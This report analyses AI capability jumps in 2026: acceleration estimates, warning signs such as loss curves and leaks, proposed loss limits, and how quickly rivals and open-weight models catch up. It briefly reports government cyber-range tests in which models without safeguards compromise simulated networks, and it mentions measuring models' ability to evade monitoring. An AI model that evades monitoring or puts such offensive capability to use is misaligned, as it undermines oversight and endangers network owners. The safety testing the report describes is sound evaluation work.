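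METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The AECI estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

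The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because AECI understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were relative to later ones, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. For a buyer who can choose any supplier, 1.4 is the more useful number, and it is consistent with very little acceleration.

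METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

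nostalgebraist offers a simpler account. Because OpenAI was in front for much of the period after its scores sped up in 2024, its acceleration looked like the whole industry's. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. They had their own in late 2025, also roughly twofold. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the earlier one, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

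Epoch AI's scores support the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's speed-up, however, looks much larger than twofold. Its score rose by less than 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024), then by 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro.

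The size of the speed-up that METR's explanation requires is another reason for caution. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if compute and methods had each contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four with compute still contributing one would require three units from methods, three times as many as before.

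Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the output without more experiments requires nine times (3²) as much work. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, and thinks that about ten times may now be necessary because the easier discoveries have been made. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 times, but METR put little weight on these. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with that finding, unless AI is extraordinarily helpful to people while still needing their direction. Cotra takes the calculation as a sign of how powerful AI assistance has become, but something else could equally well have caused part of the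 acceleration.

The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and the scores should curve upwards. If reinforcement learning is the cause, progress should settle at its new pace or slow down. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. dprkay suspects that this share is already too high to double again. On either account, the faster pace comes from a change in how a company does research rather than from one large training run, and buyers can see that change build up over several releases.

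### Progress on work that is harder to check

All of these indices favour tasks with clear answers. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks that software can check was still exponential, but models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

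Real work inside the laboratories shows a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters infer from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some difference is expected because companies' internal tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but a factor of 30 or 40 is very large. A model could therefore make a record jump on an index while changing much less of the work that most organisations pay for.

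### Sudden success on particular tasks

An average over many tests can hide a jump in capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports an example. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never compromised this one, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April.

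The task was easier than a real attack because the models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, models went from never completing the task to always completing it in a single generation.

The underlying ability did not necessarily jump by as much. As with the 100-step tasks described earlier, a moderate gain in ability can take a model from rare success to near certainty. A model with no recorded successes may also have some ability, since one with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. But an organisation that relies on its network being too difficult for AI to break into has to respond to the success rate, however much the underlying ability changed. A jump could matter most to buyers when it crosses this kind of threshold, and the ECI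 gave no specific warning of it.

AI had several sudden successes in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which used a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model to refute two long-standing assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about the difficulty of problems had relied on. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the machine-checked proof. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

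Open problems, like the cyber range, make progress look more sudden than it is, because a proof either works or it doesn't. The October paper lowered one running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992, a change of 0.04%, which was enough to refute the assumption. Models had also been getting better at mathematics for years. Epoch AI's mathematics index was one of the three measures on which progress sped up with reasoning models, and by July 2026 two Chinese companies had reported perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who followed those results had some reason to expect models to solve research problems next.

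OpenAI associates its models' mathematical breakthroughs with a particular level of pretraining loss, so better pretraining may well have helped. But OpenAI was not the only laboratory with this ability. It released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of a separate refutation ten days earlier, without human input.

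## Signs that could warn of a jump

Laboratories often know about an advance weeks or months before they sell it. Anthropic, for example, had a model that could do original mathematics before its customers could use one. A buyer about to sign a long contract would want some advance warning of such a change.

A sign helps a buyer only if it comes early enough to change the decision and is right often enough to trust. Because jumps are rare, even a good sign will often be wrong. Suppose one major release in 20 is a jump, and a sign appears before 80% of jumps and 20% of ordinary releases. In 100 releases, the sign would appear before four of the five jumps and 19 of the 95 ordinary releases, so a jump would follow only four of its 23 appearances, or 17%.

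### Chips and data centres

Construction gives the longest notice. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and outsiders can follow the work through planning documents, power contracts and satellite images. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from three quantities:

training compute = money spent on hardware × useful operations per second per dollar × length of the run in seconds

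An invented $5 billion cluster that delivers 10¹⁰ useful operations per second per dollar and trains for 100 days would supply

(5 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. If a new data centre allowed a run ten times larger than the previous record only a year after that record was set, the new run would be about six months ahead of trend.

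According to Epoch AI, the length of leading training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, a run far above trend will need many more chips, which are harder to hide than a few extra months of training.

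However, a new data centre only shows what a laboratory could train. The company may use the chips to serve customers or divide them among smaller runs. Public records of training compute lag behind events, because Epoch AI can add a model to its data only after somebody announces it. In May 2025 its median projection was about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, so a run of that size would not stand out by itself. A buyer who watched only for larger pretraining runs would miss gains in science and coding that come from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan treats as a separate stage of training.

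Regular reports of how a laboratory divides its chips would be more specific. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. A sudden shift of chips from serving customers to training would be a better sign than a new building, though it could also mean the laboratory was running more small experiments.

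### Loss during and after a run

Once a large run starts, its engineers can compare the loss with the forecast from smaller runs. A loss well below the forecast would be evidence of a jump, weeks or months before the run ended. Kaplan confirms that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The later stages of training add more time before release.

Outsiders could see none of this until November 2026. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The chart OpenAI published gives some advance notice, because it includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. Buyers therefore know that OpenAI has a better base model, but not when they can buy a product made from it.

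A low loss can be a false alarm. According to Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team preferred loss to benchmarks and believed that small improvements in loss could bring disproportionately large gains in capability. GPT-4.5 improved on earlier models of its kind but did not reset the market. Loss can also miss a jump. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower loss, which is why loss gave no hint of o1.

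Pachocki considers an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that AI itself would contribute to the discoveries. "Conceivable" is a weak claim, and the comparison with mathematics is imperfect. Software can check a formal proof with little computation, so an AI can make many failed attempts. Researchers have to test a training method by training models with it, and a method that works in small runs may work less well in a large one. If the avalanche came, the earliest public evidence would probably be loss falling faster at several laboratories within a few months, provided they kept publishing their figures.

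### Proposals for limits on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If OpenAI's first limit were a loss of 0.70, it would have to stop or shorten any run it expected to go lower. Other laboratories would need their own equivalent figures, since each measures loss on its own code.

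Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, list four weaknesses of this measure that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses, which measure models' errors in predicting text, are hard to compare across laboratories. A given loss also isn't tied to a test of any particular danger, it doesn't reflect later training, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make losses comparable by testing every laboratory's models on the same text.

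They worry more about cheating. In an extreme case, a company could train a model never to write the letter Z. It could also change its tokenizer, train the model to predict several tokens at once, or add training text that raises the loss in a way that is hard to undo. It may be unclear whether such a change counts as cheating. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

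Their objection that unused methods would pile up under a limit bears directly on the chance of a jump. Suppose a limit lasts 18 months, during which methods improve threefold a year and available compute grows fourfold a year. The first run afterwards would have

3^1.5 × 4^1.5 ≈ 42

times the effective compute of the last one. On the Chinchilla law, that would roughly halve the reducible loss.

Larsen and colleagues expect such a company to return to something close to its original trend. That return would not be a discontinuity relative to the trend before the limit, but a customer who signed a contract during the pause could see a year and a half of progress arrive at once. This would be one of the easiest jumps to foresee, because everyone would know when the limit was due to end. There would be no such warning if a company secretly broke the agreement or used stolen methods.

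Other ways of slowing AI have the same problem. A laboratory that moves chips away from research can move them back, and a rule that delays releases lets finished models accumulate. Larsen and colleagues still support limits on loss, because delay is valuable in itself and regulators could lift a limit gradually. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into pretraining methods. But they think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. In that case, limiting loss would not prevent a jump, and monitoring it would not give warning of one.

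Kaplan would use several measures together: models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposes sharing data with OpenAI and other laboratories. The Rupture Brief notes that he raises the idea of evaluators working inside the laboratories, which neither of OpenAI's recent essays on the subject mentions. An overall capability score also reflects reinforcement learning, but it is available later than loss, because the laboratory first needs a model that can attempt the tests.

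### How far AI speeds up research

If AI makes research faster, the laboratories should notice before their customers do, so Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development AI performs. That share can be misleading, because AI could write nearly all the code for a project and barely shorten the project if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips. Surveys of staff can mislead too, because people are poor judges of how long the same work would have taken without AI.

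Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a narrower test of how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and training small language models. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a common AI chip. The model then reads the results and designs the next experiment. It can use 40 hours of chip time within a 120-hour limit.

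Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI coder. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs ÷ chip time the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

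The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months (interval 1.7 to 5) after that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace. Recent models have therefore mostly become quicker at reaching good results. That could let a laboratory do more research with the same chips, which suggests a faster trend more than a single model far ahead of the trend.

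TasteVal could also give a false alarm because its tasks are tidier than real research, each with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks that difference could be chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a small improvement was real or noise. None of 540 submissions by models contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

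The test measures models already on sale, so it cannot give advance warning of a jump in those models. A high score is a sign about the models that researchers will build with the tested model's help, perhaps several months later.

### Unreleased models and outside testers

The most direct sign is the test score of a finished model that is not yet on sale. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before announcing it. Two outside organizations, Epoch AI and METR, also tested the model before release, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

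Buyers rarely see such scores in time and could easily misread them. Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and too few results link it to the public index to compare the two directly. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and multi-step computer work, while the public index depends more on difficult mathematics. An unreleased model could be far ahead on one index and ordinary on the other. Its owner may also never sell it, as happened with Claude 3.5 Opus.

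Governments get access to some models before the public does. In the United States, voluntary arrangements allow up to 30 days of early access. Government tests focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, so an alarming result may mean little to a company that wants help with contracts or invoices. The results also tend to come too late to warn buyers. For example, the UK AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

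### The Mythos leak and other inside information

The public first learned of Mythos Preview from leaked documents. On 27 March 2026, 11 days before Anthropic's announcement, TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's leaked 'Mythos' model described as step-change in AI capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was testing the model with selected customers. The leak described a new series, Capybara, that was larger and more intelligent than Opus. Mythos scored much higher in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

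The leak was right that an unusual model was coming and that cybersecurity was among its strengths. "Step change" fairly described the model's hacking ability but overstated its overall capability, which was perhaps three or four months ahead of trend. The reported prices of $100 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens were useless for planning, because output normally costs several times as much as input.

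Public statements by staff can give more notice than a leak, but they are usually vaguer. Greg Brockman's remark that Spud represented two years of research was a clue to OpenAI's recovery in pretraining. But companies have reasons to sound excited, since they want customers, investors and recruits. A leak may come from someone with the same interests, and repetition in the press doesn't make it more reliable.

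### Forecasts and prediction markets

Forecasters can publish an estimate years ahead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents will do on particular tests. Some predict a test score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models, and use that to predict the score.

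These methods all depend on past relationships continuing, so they can't predict a break from those relationships. They are more useful for setting a baseline. A buyer who writes down a forecast before a new model is released can measure the model against that forecast instead of a trend chosen to suit the result.

More elaborate forecasts depend heavily on their inputs. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. One set of eight tasks can therefore move a forecast by more than a year and a half, so a sudden change in the forecast is weak evidence that anything has changed in the laboratories.

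On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. An employee trading on inside knowledge could move the public price before an announcement, but in a market with few traders, a rumour could move it just as far. A contract on which company will have the top-ranked model next month pays the same whether the winner leads by one point or by 20, so its price gives little indication of the size of a jump.

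### The signs before four releases

The table compares the signs available before four notable releases with what the models turned out to be.

| Release | Visible beforehand | Outcome | Would the signs have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, late 2024 | Press rumours of a reasoning project. Inside OpenAI, no meaningful fall in loss. | About 16 months ahead of the trend for other models | The rumours pointed to the right method but not the size. Loss and chip counts would have missed it. |
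| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Reports that large runs had disappointed. Inside OpenAI, a clear fall in loss. | About four months ahead of other non-reasoning models, but behind reasoning models | The public reports were a good guide. Loss alone would have suggested too much. |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The leak, 11 days earlier. Inside Anthropic, weeks of use by staff. | Perhaps three or four months ahead of trend overall, and further ahead in cybersecurity | The leak gave the right direction but exaggerated the general gain. |
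| GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 | Brockman's remark about Spud, and steady gains in public tests. Inside OpenAI, a rapid fall in loss. | Beat a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never had, with no clear break in general capability | Public trends fitted the general result. No public sign pointed to the sudden success on that network. |

Two months before GPT-4.5's release, the public had some reason for caution. Understanding AI noted that leading laboratories had spent a year releasing surprisingly strong small models, but no larger ones dramatically better than the previous best. OpenAI's loss then fell rapidly in 2026, so this evidence was a good short-term warning but a poor guide to the longer term.

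For GPT-6 Astra, the most informative evidence came out only afterwards. OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief. An outsider who noticed the gap at the time could not have known whether it came from a technical failure, a chip shortage or a deliberate pause.

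These four releases can't show how often each sign gives a false alarm, because all of them attracted attention. A fair test would also count the rumours, new data centres and promising training losses that came before ordinary models, but nobody outside the laboratories has a complete list.

### What a customer can watch

The most useful thing a customer without inside access can do is compare each new record on a public index with the range expected in advance. This reveals a jump only once the model is released, but that may be early enough to delay signing a contract. Todd's favourite single test is METR's time horizon, because it covers the coding and research work that could speed up AI development. A law firm should give more weight to its own test, such as 50 past jobs that current models failed, which it can run on the day a new model comes out.

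Between releases, a change in the slope of the loss curves could signal a jump. Mowshowitz argues that the path of loss within one family of models matters most at first, even if nobody can compare companies directly. On 30 November he called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their loss curves, and Anthropic did four days later. TasteVal's next results would also help, especially if the quality of models' final results started to improve faster too.

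Several independent signs are stronger evidence than one. In the example at the start of this section, two independent signs of the same quality would raise the chance of a jump from 17% to 46%. But a leak, a press report and a move in a prediction market may all come from the same employee, and would then count as little more than one sign.

Labs are most likely to keep secret the signs that would be most useful to outsiders. News of a training loss far below forecast, or of a method that makes training much cheaper, would help rivals as well as customers. Concern about helping rivals is also why Anthropic redacted METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that something important is missing. The missing evidence might not have given them a clear warning, because METR found that much of it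 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

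## How fast rivals catch up, and what a jump costs them

A buyer who hears of a jump can pay for the new model or wait for a rival to match it. The better choice depends largely on how long the lead will last. For past models we can calculate it:

lead = date a rival first offers an equally capable model − date the leader offered its own

Both are dates when customers could use the models, so time spent inside a laboratory doesn't count.

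### How long past leads lasted

The table applies this rule to scores and release dates from Epoch AI, counting only other companies' models as rivals.

| Leading model | Release | First rival to score as high | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
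| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

Only GPT-4's lead lasted about as long as a one-year contract. o3's 216-day lead depends partly on a very small difference in scores. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out after 84 days and scored 146.91 against o3's 147.06, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If near misses counted as catching up, o3's lead would fall to 84 days and o1's to 69, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of it. GPT-4's lead wouldn't shrink in this way, because no other company's model came within five points of it before Claude 3 Opus.

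A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI held the record from April to November 2025 by following o3 with o3-pro and GPT-5. A customer choosing a supplier for the year would have seen a seven-month lead, even though each model was soon out of date.

The current lead may last longer than most. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, while the best models in October had scored 169. The new score was about five months ahead of Epoch AI's earlier trend, much further than any other record-holder since reasoning models arrived, and at the top of the expected range. It is the best evidence so far of a general jump in 2026, but it is not conclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that no model on sale had matched Claude Fable 5.2 on a different index by 3 December. If the best rival improves exactly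 along the old trend, it will reach 174 around April 2027.

### When rivals matched Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview has no public score on the general index, so the most direct comparisons come from hacking tests. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On expert-level tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in two of ten attempts. The institute estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

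That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. The institute, known as AISI, also tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the newer version also completed a harder network, Cooling Tower, three times, and no other model had completed it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic gave its partners this stronger version. Some of the early tests were also so easy for both models that they could not have revealed a gap.

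Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. By October, GPT-6 Astra had passed both, scoring 171 points against 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5. On this index, Anthropic's lead over other companies therefore lasted more than 16 days but no more than six and a half months.

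Most customers could not buy Mythos Preview in April, but they could buy GPT-5.5. For them, Anthropic's lead existed only in the test results.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once such a model can do a job, many hosting companies can sell it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The time open-weight models take to match a leader's capability is therefore roughly the longest the leader can charge a large premium for it.

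Raschka measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

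Other researchers have estimated the lag with different tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
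|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| METR time horizons, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates of three months and of six or seven differ partly because they measure different abilities. Open-weight models have been further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, also judged that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June, was still significantly less capable than the best closed US models. The estimates also differ because of when they were made. Epoch AI published its figure in October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, when the leading open-weight model for hacking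 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The choice of index can greatly change a model's measured lag. Raschka puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, exactly the time since OpenAI released o1-preview. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored higher than o1-preview, so the first closed model to match it was the full o1, released only 34 days before R1. A small difference in R1's score moved its lag by more than three months, because the top score among closed models rises only when a new model beats it.

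Epoch AI puts the average gap on its general index at 8 points. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, that would be nearly seven months of progress, longer than the four months measured by dates.

Public tests may also overstate open-weight models' abilities, if developers tune the models to questions that anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. A buyer's own work is more like a private test, so the longer estimate may be more realistic.

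There is little sign that the lag is disappearing. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and then fell. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated the narrowing gap on one index to predict when it would reach zero. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of three months.

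### DeepSeek-R1 and the copying of ideas

The cheapest way to catch up is to learn what the leader did. A rival that knows a method works can stop spending money on the alternatives, even if it has to work out the details itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

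DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a rival catching up in language models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned at length before answering, and published the model's weights and a description of its training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

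DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. The insurer's report from the opening example, with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, would have cost $4.20 with o1 and about 15 cents with R1, a ratio of 27. This is close to the thirtyfold saving given in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. R1 scored about three points less than o1 on the general index, so for many jobs a buyer gave up little by switching.

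Ideas also spread when researchers talk or change employers. For example, researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral. But leaders also benefit from such moves because they can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Leaders can also read what open-weight developers publish.

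A rival that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still be three months behind if a training run takes three months, unless it already had a suitable base model. In practice rivals also have to test what they hear, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai's Chinese name) still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final runs. A lead of 23 or 47 days is too short for a rival to have copied much, so the rival must already have been working on a similar model.

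### Training on a leader's outputs

A rival can also train its own model on the leading model's answers to a large number of questions, a method usually called distillation. The answers contain worked solutions, so the rival's smaller model learns from good examples that would have been expensive to produce by trial and error.

DeepSeek demonstrated this by training smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba on R1's outputs. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. About four billion tokens of R1's output may be enough for such training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

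Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed to match a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but less than ten. Distilled models may do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other tasks. They also still need their own reinforcement learning to handle long tasks.

### Falling compute requirements

Even a rival that copied nothing would need less compute each year to reach a given level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the decline by relating a model's capability C to its training compute F:

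C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, from Meta, because the models within a family used the same methods and differed mainly in scale. They then measured how quickly b rose among the best models. With k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

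e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* range from one (no progress) to 50, mainly because the three families give very different values of k. The approach also assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally, which is often untrue.

If sixfold is right, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present level in

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

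If a follower's own compute also grew fourfold a year, it would need about nine months to catch up. Open-weight developers are catching up faster than that, so copying and distillation are probably helping them, or methods are improving more than sixfold a year. Better methods limit how long a lead lasts, but they never put the follower in front, because the leader benefits from them too.

Magic, a small company, reported a much larger saving in September. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a base model that predicts unseen code as well as DeepSeek's V4 Pro but was trained with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. The company credits tens of changes to the model's design, training method and data. It then spent about $4 million training a version with ten times the compute, and that version beat every open-weight base model the company tested.

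The comparison covers only pretraining, and Magic had tuned its data for coding and AI research. After a short period of reinforcement learning, the larger version solved 72% of a set of competition math problems, compared with 65% for the finished V4 Pro and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But if others can reproduce even a fifth of the saving, the cost of a very large pretraining run will protect its owner for less time than the claim assumes.

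### What could make a lead last longer

Chips are the leaders' strongest protection. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a gap that large. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, partly because of US export controls. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

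Secrecy gives a lab limited protection once it releases a model, because rivals can see from the release what is possible. Withholding the model protects it better, but the lab loses sales. Outsiders can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use, and rivals may not know which results to aim for. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for safety reasons, but the restriction would also have made distillation harder.

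A leader can also use a withheld model for its own research. In April, Epoch AI thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow. Customers are another source of advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may use reinforcement learning based directly on user feedback, which developers of downloadable models mostly don't see.

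All of this protects the leader much better against small companies than against its closest rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have many chips, their own unreleased models and millions of users, so if one makes a jump, the others have the means to follow.

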